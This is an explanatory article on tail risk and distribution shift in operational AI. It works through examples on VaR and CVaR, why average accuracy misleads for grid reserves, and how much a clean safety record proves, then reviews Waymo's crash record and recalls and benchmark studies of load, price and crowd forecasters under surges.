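# Tail risk and distribution shift in operational AI: demand surges, correlated disruptions, sensor degradation and congestion cascades

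## What are tail risk and distribution shift in an operational AI system?

Operational AI is artificial intelligence whose forecasts, scenarios or actions are used directly to run a physical or service system, such as a power grid, a delivery fleet or a hospital. Tail risk is the danger from such a system's rare, extreme outcomes, which lie in the "tail" of its probability distribution. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and the conditions in which it is used. The two are separate problems and mostly need separate remedies, but people confuse them, probably because a single event, such as a record cold snap, can involve both.

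### Forecasters, scenario generators and decision-makers

Much operational AI only makes forecasts. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, which serves about 90% of the state's electric load, uses machine learning to predict how much charge the state's batteries hold and how much power its large flexible users will draw, from two hours to a week ahead. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the combined forecast averages the results of seven models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. In England, 50 National Health Service organisations use a tool that predicts how many people will need emergency care on a given day. Its inputs include temperature forecasts, hospital admissions and the day of the week, and managers use the result to plan shifts and beds, according to the UK government's *Faster treatments and support for health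 workers as AI tackles A&E bottlenecks* (December 2025).

A forecaster gives a best estimate, perhaps with a range around it, while a scenario generator produces many complete possible futures so that planners can test a plan against each. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) gives a logistics example with one plant and one distribution centre. A model generates paths of customer demand, shipping times and plant capacity, and a replenishment policy then sets how much to make and ship in each period. The generated futures form the nominal distribution, which planners estimate from data and plan for by default. An ordinary plan minimises average cost over this distribution.

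The replenishment policy is already a decision-maker because it acts. Driverless cars are the clearest example in mobility because the software itself chooses the path through traffic. Dai and colleagues cite a Waymo recall, disclosed in December 2025, over a software fault that could cause the company's cars to pass stopped school buses.

The boundaries between these roles are not firm, because a forecast that people rarely revise is close to a decision. The trade outlet Verdict reports that the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec put deep neural networks into production for load forecasting in October 2023. According to LF Energy, the Linux Foundation's energy project, this reduced human intervention in the forecasts by 95%.

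Still, the system's role matters because it affects how and when people discover errors. If an emergency-department forecast falls forty patients short, the staff know by evening. If a scenario generator never produces a double outage, planners see a plan that passed every test and discover the omission only when a double outage occurs. An autonomous decision-maker may already have acted on an error by the time anyone checks.

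### Tails, and two ways to measure them

How much danger sits in a tail depends on how quickly the tail thins out. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than that of any exponential distribution. Formally, for every rate μ > 0, however small, the ratio of P(X > x) to e^(−μx) grows without bound as x increases. (If it does so only along some sequence of ever larger x, that is enough.)

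For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the chance of a value above 10 is about 1 in 22,000, and the chance of a value above 20 is about 1 in 485 million. For the heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with P(X > x) = 1/x² for x of at least 1, the corresponding chances are 1 in 100 and 1 in 400, so doubling the threshold only divides the probability by four.

Adult heights roughly follow the Gaussian bell curve, whose tail is lighter than the exponential's, so nobody is ten times as tall as the average. By contrast, Nair and colleagues list the number of households affected by a blackout among the quantities in which researchers have observed heavy tails. They warn that the first such findings in a new field often rest on flawed statistics. For instance, better analysis did not support early claims of heavy tails in the structure of the power network.

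Value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR), both common in finance, measure the tail of a loss distribution. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) defines VaR at level α as the smallest z for which the loss X satisfies P(X ≤ z) ≥ α. At the 95% level, losses exceed the VaR with a probability of at most 5%, and CVaR, also called expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The method for minimising CVaR comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*.

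Take two imaginary delivery depots and 100 days of losses at each, in thousands of dollars.

| | Depot A | Depot B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 quiet days, loss per day | 2 | 1 |
| 35 busier days, loss per day | 2 | 2 |
| Five bad days | 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 | 10, 14, 16, 20, 80 |
| Average over 100 days | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 95% VaR | 2 | 2 |
| 95% CVaR | 16 | 28 |

The 95% VaR is the 95th of the 100 daily losses, ordered from smallest to largest, which is 2 at both depots. The 95% CVaR is the average of the remaining five losses, which is 80/5 = 16 at depot A and 140/5 = 28 at depot B. (If the chosen percentage includes only part of a day, CVaR counts that part. At 95.5%, it counts the worst four days in full and half of the fifth.) A manager who compared average losses or VaR would judge the depots equally good. If depot B's worst day had brought a loss of 800 instead of 80, the depot's VaR would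 still be 2, but its CVaR would be 172.

Sarykalin and colleagues caution, however, that VaR estimates are statistically more stable than CVaR estimates, and that VaR can be the better measure when the model of the far tail is poor, because it leaves that tail out. CVaR helps only if the extreme losses are estimated correctly. At depot B, a single day supplies 57% of the sum behind the CVaR, and a different hundred days might well not include such a day.

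Depot B performs better on most days but has the worse tail. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests that AI may change a workflow similarly, lowering typical errors or processing times while adding a small chance of catastrophic failure. Perrier simulates a pipeline of demand forecasting, warehouse picking and last-mile delivery. With probability 1 − ε, the picking robot's time comes from a distribution fitted to conventional machines; with a small probability ε, it comes from a heavy-tailed one. Data on AI failures are scarce, so ε comes from expert judgement. The simulation therefore lets a firm explore the possibility of such failures but gives little evidence of how often real robots fail this way.

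### Rare, unprecedented, or changed

Suppose a grid operator's load forecast fails badly in a cold snap. There are several quite different things that may have gone wrong.

If the cold snap was rare but the training data include a few like it, and such weather is no more common than it used to be, there is no distribution shift. The developers trained the model on the right distribution, but it performs badly in a rare part of it. *Load Forecasting Initiative*, from the US power industry's research institute, EPRI, notes that modern load forecasts are accurate on average but can struggle in extreme events. Its motivating example is Winter Storm Elliott of December 2022, and it proposes adding more varied examples to the training data.

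Or the cold may have been more severe than any in the data. The model then has to extrapolate, and its accuracy on past winters is only weak evidence of how well it will extrapolate.

Or the relationship between weather and load may have changed permanently. As households replace gas boilers with heat pumps, they use more electricity on a −10°C night than they did ten years ago. If X is the inputs (temperature, hour of the week) and Y is the outcome (load), this changes P(Y | X), the distribution of load given those inputs, whereas a run of colder winters would change only P(X). A change in P(Y | X) is usually called concept shift. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites work in which Liu and colleagues found it to be the main source of lost accuracy across a wide range of real shifts. EPRI has looked for it in 75 US grid areas by fitting separate models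 for each year from 2000 to 2023 and tracking how the dependence of load on temperature and sunlight changed. Concept shift can make a forecast wrong even on a mild day, so the failure need not involve the tail.

Tail risk and distribution shift are harder to tell apart after the fact than to define. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model that predicts employment from census records. It is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data come from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The paper's method splits such a drop into the effects of more frequent hard but familiar cases, a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes, and cases that were infrequent or absent in training. For operations, it would be better to separate infrequent cases from absent ones, because an engineer can give extra weight to cold snaps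 in the training data but can't do so if none were recorded.

With this method, analysts can compare the old relationship with the new one only at inputs that occur in both datasets. If the temperature has never before reached −30°C, they cannot tell from the data whether the relationship has changed or the model has extrapolated badly. Cai and colleagues recommend collecting more of the unfamiliar cases and retraining, which is sensible for Maryland but impossible for a storm that has not happened yet.

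### What it means to train a generative model

A generative model is a program that produces new examples resembling those in a dataset. Many take random numbers as input and convert them into structured output, such as an image, a paragraph, or a week of hourly electricity demand. A large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, controls the conversion.

Training is the search for good parameters. Developers choose an objective, a formula that scores how well the model matches the data, and a computer adjusts the parameters in small steps to improve the score, usually averaged over the training examples. A language model scores higher when it gives more probability to the word that actually came next. For a diffusion model, the computer adds noise to real examples and scores how well the model removes it. Flow-based models, which Dai and colleagues favour for operations, move random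 starting points along fixed paths until the points are distributed like the data.

None of these standard objectives contains a term for how much a mistake would cost the operator. The day that lost 80 is one example in a dataset of 100 days at depot B.

### The claim about standard objectives

A stressed regime is a state of the system in which demand, failures, sensing or congestion are far from ordinary conditions. A demand surge pushes a system with finite capacity past a threshold, beyond which a small further rise in arrivals makes queues grow very fast. Correlated disruptions are failures that a plan treated as separate but that happen together, as when one ice storm brings down power lines and stops gas plants. When sensors degrade, their readings drift or drop out, and the software acts on wrong information about a system that may be working normally. Congestion cascades come from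 interactions between parts of a system. In a supply chain, for example, each firm pads its orders a little to be safe, and these adjustments add up at every step upstream until a modest change in sales becomes a large swing in orders at the factory.

Dai and colleagues name these four regimes when they argue that operational safety "is rarely about being right on average" and has to do with not failing under stress. They then add a claim about the technology: "Standard GenAI objectives reward typical-case fidelity and smooth away rare structures" that planners ought to confront. (GenAI is generative AI, and typical-case fidelity is closeness to the data when most of the cases that count are ordinary ones.)

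The point about safety is an old one in optimisation. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, called it "generally ridiculous" to impose constraints only on average, and asked who would be satisfied with a structure that was safe only on average. Averages suit long-run operation, where the ups and downs can safely cancel out.

Unlike the rest, the part about generative objectives implies a testable prediction, that a generative model trained in the standard way will produce extremes that are rarer or milder than those in the data. Dai and colleagues report no experiment on this and cite no source for it. They describe their article as "conceptual and design-oriented" and disclaim any empirical superiority for the flow-based models they recommend. Elsewhere, they make the weaker claim that a certain kind of generator underrepresents tails "unless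 training is redesigned" for rare regimes, which leaves open how much redesign is needed.

The article was written by operations researchers, who study mathematical planning and scheduling. They argue that their field should supply what generative AI lacks, including plans that hold up under the worst plausible distribution and monitoring with fallback rules. One of them, Yao Xie, helped develop several of the generative methods that the article puts forward. These ties are a reason to look for evidence from people who aren't offering the remedy, though not a reason to think the argument is wrong.

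As worded, the claim also covers only generative models. The seven models behind ERCOT's combined forecast are decision trees and similar regression methods, which are not generative. If forecasters like these also fail in extreme conditions, generative objectives cannot be the whole explanation. The cause might be that both kinds of model average errors over mostly ordinary cases, or it might be that extreme events are scarce in any dataset, which a better objective would do much less to fix.

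## Why can a model that is accurate on average be unsafe to rely on?

The usual measures of accuracy depend only on how far a forecast was from the truth, but the harm an error does also depends on how much slack the operator has. Suppose a power grid keeps 20 units of spare capacity in reserve. If the demand forecast is 5 or 15 units too low, the reserve covers the gap at little expense. If it is 25 units too low, the operator has to cut some customers off. The harm stays almost flat up to 20 units and rises very steeply after that, so one large error can do more harm than hundreds of small ones.

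The direction of the error matters too. Travis Kavulla of the power producer NRG Energy told S&P Global (2023) that overestimates of demand may commit power plants that aren't needed, while underestimates leave out plants that take longer to start. Grid operators typically forecast on the high side, giving up some accuracy for the safety of having more plants ready to run.

### Two forecasters and a reserve

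Suppose that out of 1,000 days, 990 are ordinary and 10 bring a surge in demand. Forecaster A is off by 1 unit on ordinary days but underestimates every surge by 40. Forecaster B is off by 5 units on ordinary days and underestimates every surge by 10. The operator holds a reserve of 20 units, and each unit of shortage beyond that reserve costs 1,000.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
| --- | --- | --- |
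| Error on each of 990 ordinary days | 1 | 5 |
| Underestimate on each of 10 surge days | 40 | 10 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.39 | 5.05 |
| Mean squared error | 17.0 | 25.8 |
| Shortage on each surge day | 20 | 0 |
| Total cost of shortages | 200,000 | 0 |

A is more accurate than B on both measures, but only A causes a shortage. Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors. Mean squared error squares each error first, so an error of 40 counts 1,600 times as much as an error of 1. A's mean squared error is still slightly lower than B's, but with 16 surges instead of 10, B's would be lower. A would keep the lower mean absolute error until 118 of the 1,000 days were surges. Neither formula includes the size of the reserve or the cost of a shortage, so there is no reason to expect the forecaster with the lower error to be the cheaper one.

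It would be easy to blame averaging itself, but an expected cost is an average too, and it gets this case right. On any given day, A has a 1% chance of causing a shortage of 20 units, so its expected cost is 0.01 × 20 × 1,000 = 200 a day, and B's is zero. An expected cost computed with the right loss and the right probabilities ranks B first. Dai and colleagues write that in high-stakes settings "expected performance is a weak guide", because improbable regimes can dominate the cost to society. That is true if performance means accuracy. If it means cost, the improbable regimes are already in the expectation, weighted by the damage they do. (An operator that a single disaster could bankrupt may still want more caution than this, for instance by making CVaR the objective.)

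Whether A is dangerous also depends on what the operator knows about it. An operator who knows that A misses surges by 40 can hold 40 units of reserve. Each of the 20 extra units would be used on 1% of days and save 1,000 each time, so it is worth holding if it costs less than 10 a day. But an operator who sizes the reserve from A's average error of 1.39 is likely to hold too little, because even 20 units would look excessive.

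An operator who has the costs right can still misjudge the probabilities. If each day independently has a 1% chance of a surge, a 100-day record has a 37% chance of containing none. In a record without surges, neither forecaster causes a shortage, and A is more accurate every day. The right loss function doesn't help, because there are no surges to apply it to.

North American grid operators ran into both problems during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. Their load forecasts were off by up to 9%, according to S&P Global, against a usual target of no more than 3%. Operators typically judge their forecasts by mean absolute percentage error, which one bad day barely changes. An operator whose forecasts miss by 2% on 364 days of the year and by 9% on the other has an average error of 2.02%, well within the target. Alison Silverstein, a consultant who used to work for the Texas and federal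 energy regulators, called this kind of evaluation "wholly inappropriate", since "what matters is not the mean but the misses". Relevant data were also scarce. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, searched its December records and found no day that came close to the temperatures expected for 23 December.

### How much a clean record can prove

Suppose a system has come through n trials without failing, and that the trials are independent and share the same failure probability p. The chance of such a run is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck, so statisticians rule out every p for which the chance is below 5%. The largest p that survives is the 95% upper bound:

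(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. This bound is 3 divided by the number of trials, where 3 is −ln 0.05 (about 2.996) rounded up.

The rule works for distances too. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per mile, the chance of none in R miles is e^(−λR), as *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) sets out. A target of 7.1 failures per billion miles, with a safety factor of 2, requires about 844 million miles without a failure. The best-known calculation of this kind is from RAND, a US research institute, and starts from the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers in the United States. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a driverless fleet would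 have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. Injuries are more common, at about 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same rule requires only about 4 million miles without an injury.

None of this is new. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complains that RAND's researchers cite neither of two aerospace works that preceded theirs by almost 25 years, one by Butler and Finelli and the other by Littlewood and Strigini.

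People more often get n wrong. It counts the independent occasions on which the system could have failed in the way that matters, and a long record may contain very few of them. Ten years of hourly load forecasts cover 87,600 hours, which makes 3/n about 0.003%. But if the worry is severe cold, and those ten years contain four severe cold snaps, n is 4. The hours within one cold snap are not separate trials, because a model that misjudges the first evening will probably misjudge the next morning for the same reason. The 3/n shortcut is too crude for so small an n, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53%, so a forecaster that has handled all four cold snaps might still fail in about half of future ones. MISO's n for a December day like the 23rd was zero, so its record put no bound on the failure rate.

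Engineers can sometimes raise n by re-enacting a rare event, though they can't do this for a continental cold snap. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which counts failures per "demand" instead of per mile, has an example in which testers re-enact a rare traffic situation 1,000 times on a test track, each time drawing the details at random from a distribution fitted beforehand. With no failures, the bound for that situation would fall to 0.3%, if the track is enough like the road and the distribution is right.

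One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the testers can restore the original bound with 58% more trials. This assumes that they had no strong beliefs beforehand. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) examines the same problem for assessors who start with various cautious beliefs about the software. Under one of these beliefs, a single failure reduces confidence to zero, and no finite number of later successes restores it.

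These bounds also require the system and its surroundings to stay the same. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that software updates and changing environments can break this assumption, although they think the simple models can still be a useful approximation. Under a strict reading, every update resets n to zero. That seems too strict, since a new release shares most of its code with the old one, so the old record is still some evidence about the new one. The formula doesn't specify how much weight to give that record, so this is a matter of judgement.

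### Waymo's crash record and its recalls

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is roughly 180 crashes in total, compared with over 1,000 at the human rate. Crashes that caused a serious injury or death were 95% fewer.

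These figures come from the company itself, but they are well supported. The method follows peer-reviewed work, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo over about 50 million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). With this many crashes, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

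However, the average covers only certain conditions. Waymo compares crashes only on surface streets because it has too few freeway miles, and the cities in the comparison get no appreciable snow. It pools all software releases because separating them would weaken the statistics. Although 271 million miles is almost exactly RAND's distance, the company says it still has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately. Results also vary by city, and the order of the cities evidently depends on which crashes are counted. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that IIHS found crash rates 76% lower than those of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. On Waymo's measure, which counts only injury crashes, San Francisco has the largest reduction of any city, at 90%.

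Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 illustrates the trouble with pooling data across software releases, because the miles driven on earlier releases contained no evidence about a fault that a new release introduced. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, its cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. As a result, the software sometimes classed a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known incident came on 22 September. By 17 November, it had corrected all 3,067 affected cars.

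The fault also did not show up in the crash rate, because no collisions resulted. Waymo's engineers found it while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing stopped school buses, a much more specific measure. The situation is rare per mile, as Dai and colleagues say, but a fleet that drives millions of miles a week meets many school buses. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the school district in Austin, Texas, alone documented 19 cases, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure it about software updates.

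Incidents continued after the correction. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers passed the same bus at the same stop, so comparing Waymo with an ideal driver could mislead.

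The freeway record is much shorter. Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and in a separate incident one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second such pause of the year. Waymo had made corrections after similar incidents in May, but the regulator said its cars kept entering construction zones. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

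The three cars in one closure are closer to one failure than to three, because they share an automated driver and their errors are not independent. If the software misreads a set of cones, every car in the fleet that comes along is liable to do the same. A blackout in San Francisco similarly stalled many Waymo cars at once. For the same reason, a thousand uneventful trips past one well-marked set of roadworks add little to n.

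None of these incidents contradicts the 82% figure, which covers injuries on surface streets, because they happened on freeways or hurt nobody. California's decision fits this reading. The state kept the cars off the roads where their record is short and their known failures are serious, and let them keep running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

### Where the average is the right target

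An operator should minimise average harm when losses are frequent and additive, meaning that they are separate and none makes the others worse. Ordinary road crashes are mostly like this. Waymo estimates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. A city that had kept the cars out until they could handle every conceivable closure would have had most of the crashes they avoided. Waymo cites a RAND study which modelled this choice and found that deploying cars only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the logic is sound as long as the rare failures stay small and separate.

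B's larger errors on ordinary days also cost money. If each unit of error on an ordinary day cost 51, B's errors over the 990 days would cost about 252,000. A's would cost about 50,000, and adding 200,000 for shortages would still leave A slightly cheaper. At 50 per unit, B would be slightly cheaper. The choice therefore depends on the cost per unit of ordinary-day error, which the operator can estimate from everyday data. Choosing A is not reckless if that cost is high enough and the shortages do no wider damage.

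Looking for rare failures can also waste time. Zhao and colleagues recall a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", meaning that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many of these may improve safety less than fixing a few "5-year bugs", which ordinary use is likely to reveal anyway. However, a 5,000-year bug in software that runs all day in 3,067 cars will show up about every 20 months. Severity also matters, since a fault that appears only once in 20 months may still kill somebody.

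Even when harm is additive, the total can fall while the risk to some people rises. Koopman (2025), in the same discussion as Ladkin, argues that safety involves much more than a net failure rate, and mentions "risk transfer" and other hot spots. There is no sign of such a transfer in the broad categories Waymo publishes, where injury crashes involving pedestrians are 93% below the human benchmark and those involving cyclists are 86% below it. But these categories are too broad to show whether children crossing the road to a school bus were at greater risk in autumn 2025.

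## How well do AI forecasters handle demand surges?

The average error of the better AI forecasters roughly doubled under extreme conditions in two 2026 studies, one of electricity demand in Texas and one of electricity market prices. Other studies found much smaller increases in error. The difference seems to depend mostly on whether the forecaster receives the cause of the surge as an input and whether its training data include surges with the same cause.

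### Why surges are hard to forecast

Surges are rare, so a training set contains few of them. They also tend to occur where demand responds most steeply to whatever drives it. Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia (2026), in *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience*, use the following curve for the load L on the Texas grid, in megawatts (MW), at a temperature of T degrees Celsius:

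L = 47.2T² − 1,560.6T + 51,230 below 18.5°C

L = 52.4T² − 864.5T + 35,523.9 at 18.5°C and above

| Temperature | Load on the curve (MW) | Effect of one more degree (MW) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −10°C | 71,600 | 2,600 (colder) |
| 0°C | 51,200 | 1,600 (colder) |
| 10°C | 40,300 | 700 (colder) |
| 20°C | 39,200 | 1,300 (hotter) |
| 30°C | 56,700 | 2,300 (hotter) |
| 40°C | 84,800 | 3,400 (hotter) |

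If a weather forecast is 2°C too low, a load forecast based on this curve will be about 2,700 MW too low at a true temperature of 22°C, but about 6,400 MW too low at 40°C.

The curve is also least reliable at its ends, where there are few hours of data to fit. It gives a load of 95,600 MW at 43.1°C, the temperature of the hottest hour in the data, but the load never exceeded 85,435 MW in those eight years. This may be because more heat adds little load once every air conditioner is running at full power.

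In a crisis, people may also stop behaving as they did in the training data. Shoppers who hear of a shortage buy more than they need, and a hurricane warning changes which roads are busy.

Records can understate a surge when supply runs out. A shop with 40 umbrellas in stock sells 40 whether 50 people want one or 500, so a model trained on its sales gets the same figure for both days. The same problem affects electricity data. The Texas training data include Winter Storm Uri of February 2021, when millions of people lost power. Meters recorded only the electricity customers received, so the recorded load is below actual demand in the hours when the shortage was worst.

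### Load forecasts in extreme weather

Abubakkar and colleagues trained their networks on data from 2018 to 2022 and tested them on data from 2024 and 2025. Each network forecast the load one hour ahead from the calendar and the previous 24 hours of load and weather. The researchers scored extreme events separately, counting an event as extreme if the load differed from the median of a rolling one-month window by more than three times the typical deviation. The 17,544 test hours included 142 such events.

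| Forecaster | Average error, all hours (%) | Average error, extreme events (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent network (LSTM), from earlier work | 2.20 | 4.30 |
| Convolutional network | 1.72 | 3.48 |
| Transformer | 1.28 | 2.61 |
| Weighted average of the last two | 1.18 | 2.07 |

Averaging the two networks' forecasts reduced the Transformer's error by 8% over all hours but by 21% in extreme events. Averaging probably helps more in extreme events because the two networks make different errors when the load changes abruptly.

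None of these networks is generative, so generative objectives cannot fully explain poor results in the tail. Extreme hours may simply be harder to forecast, so the doubling does not prove that the squared error the networks minimise in training is at fault.

The researchers also added two penalties during training, one for forecasts that stray too far from the temperature curve and one for forecasts that change by more than about 4,800 MW in an hour. Together, the penalties reduced the root mean squared error in extreme events by 14.7%. The 4,800 MW limit comes from the training data, where 99.5% of hourly changes were smaller. The second penalty would therefore tend to hold the forecast back in a surge that climbed faster than the limit.

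The test is easier than an operator's real task because it forecasts only one hour ahead, when most of the load is already known, whereas operators have to decide a day ahead which slow-starting plants to run. It picks extreme events by comparing load with the rest of the same month, so it catches sudden changes, including drops, better than heat waves that last for weeks. The 142 events probably belong to far fewer separate spells of weather, so they are weaker evidence than 142 independent events would be.

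*Reliable Grid Forecasting* (Hong and Lee, 2026) found a smaller effect in California. For forecasts up to 48 hours ahead, the average error was only 3.4% higher above 30°C than at lower temperatures. The two results are compatible because the Texas researchers selected hours with unusual load, while Hong and Lee selected hot hours, and a 31°C afternoon is not unusual in a Californian summer. Even in California, very large errors became more likely at both extremes of temperature, although the average error barely changed.

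Hong and Lee, who work for the forecasting company Gramm AI, also measured how much weather inputs improve forecasts. For forecasts 24 hours ahead, adding weather inputs cut one model's average error from 7.31% to 3.68%, but cut another model's error only from 4.89% to 4.72%. The second model processes each series separately, which leaves it fewer ways to combine weather with load. The exact gains are uncertain because the same model's baseline error differs between the paper's tables.

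A forecaster can also appear to handle surges well by always forecasting too high, which Hong and Lee call "fake safety". They retrained one model with an objective that gives extra weight to the tails. The reserve needed to cover 99.5% of its underestimates fell from 28.7% of the forecast to 13.8%, but its average forecast rose from 109 MW to 1,862 MW above the actual load. When they added a penalty for forecasting too high, the excess fell to 456 MW and the reserve rose only to 15.2%, so most of the improvement was real. With another model, the same penalty increased the excess to 2,027 MW.

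*Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (Neupane, 2026) compared 24 forecasting set-ups on the daily electricity use of 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq. Cold days were the hardest to forecast. A combination of several models had an error of 0.84 on days below 15°C and 0.48 on days above 35°C, where 1 is the average error, in earlier years, of repeating the value from a week before.

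This doesn't show that heat is easy to forecast in general, since demand in these homes surges on cold days. Metered demand peaks in winter, perhaps because families run much of their summer cooling on private generators that the meters don't record. The worst errors came when households turned their heaters on. Forecasts issued on 24 November 2024 had an error of 0.49, and those issued a week later had one of 1.17. Every model missed the change, including those that received temperature data, but that data was probably wrong. The same values recur to four decimal places in three separate year-long blocks, one of which covers almost the whole test period. Neupane therefore treats the value of weather inputs for these homes as unresolved.

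### Foundation models on prices, sales and crowds

A time-series foundation model is a large neural network trained on a huge, varied collection of time series so that users can apply it to a new series without further training. Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM are two examples. These models look promising for forecasting demand surges because their training data contains many more surges than any single operator's records.

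Pan and Ezzat (2026), in *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting*, tested four such models on the next day's hourly prices throughout 2025. They chose that year because it is later than the training data that most of the developers disclose, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the prices. Some versions received only past prices. Others also received covariates (related series that may help to explain the prices), namely load, solar power, gas and fuel prices. The covariates did not include weather forecasts, although load and solar power depend heavily on the weather.

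| Forecaster | Average error, ordinary hours | Average error, spikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chronos-2, prices only | 4.17 | 9.50 |
| Chronos-2 with covariates | 3.71 | 7.69 |
| TimesFM 2.5, prices only | 4.33 | 10.71 |
| TimesFM 2.5 with covariates | 4.51 | 9.23 |
| CING-LEAR, a method designed for electricity prices | 3.82 | 7.62 |
| TFT, a network trained only on this market | 7.71 | 8.97 |

Over the whole year, covariates significantly improved two of the four foundation models. They made a third, TimesFM, slightly worse in ordinary hours but 14% better in price spikes, so its average error hardly changed. An operator who looked only at the yearly average would have discarded inputs that help when prices are extreme.

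The rise in error can also be misleading. TFT's error grew by only 16% in spikes, the smallest rise of the six, because its error was already high in ordinary hours. In spikes it was still worse than both CING-LEAR, which Ezzat helped develop, and Chronos-2 with covariates. The average of those two forecasts did best, with an error of 7.22.

Pan and Ezzat define spikes as the highest 5% and the lowest 5% of the year's prices. These spikes are not very extreme, since they make up one hour in ten, and half of them are unusually low prices.

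Retail sales pose a different problem because many products sell nothing on most days. *When, Not How Much* (Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested how well 12 foundation models could rank the next 64 days or hours by how likely each was to have any activity, using data on shop sales, online purchases, taxi pickups and web page visits. On a scale where 0 is a random ranking and 1 is a perfect one, no model beat a simple rule, such as the usual seasonal pattern, by more than 0.031.

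Part of the explanation is that seven of the models report the median of their forecast distribution. If the chance of a sale is below 50%, the median is zero, so a day with a 1% chance and a day with a 49% chance get the same forecast. But models that do not report medians did no better, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The networks also contain information that is missing from their forecasts. A simple classifier trained on the internal values of six of them ranked the periods better than the model's own forecast in 29 of 30 comparisons.

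This study counts any sale as an "event", so its results provide little direct evidence about surges. But its point about medians also applies to surges. If there is a 30% chance that demand will triple tomorrow, the median forecast is still for an ordinary day. A planner preparing for a surge needs the upper part of the distribution. Some of the zeros in the sales data may also hide unmet demand, since a product that sold nothing may have been out of stock.

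Crowd managers often have no past records for training a forecasting model. Amsterdam's SAIL festival normally takes place every five years, but the pandemic prevented the 2020 event, and the 2025 festival brought about 2.5 million people to the city centre over five days. *Towards Reliable Zero-Shot Crowd Forecasting* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) applied Chronos-2 and TimesFM to pedestrian counts that 11 sensors recorded every 90 seconds. Each forecast covered the next hour and gave a range that should contain the true count 80% of the time. The researchers measured how far into the hour the true count stayed inside the range before first leaving it.

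At one sensor, the count peaked at around 40 on each of the first three days, then reached 148 on the last afternoon. Forecasts for this sensor stayed accurate for about 40 minutes on average over the daytime hours of the whole test, but for only 18 to 26 minutes during the surge, depending on the model and its settings. Li and colleagues consider 30 minutes a useful warning time for crowd managers, and none of the six set-ups reached it during the surge. This evidence comes from only one afternoon at one sensor. The models also had no information about the festival programme or the weather, so the result may be due more to the missing inputs than to the models.

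### Why a large shift can be harmless

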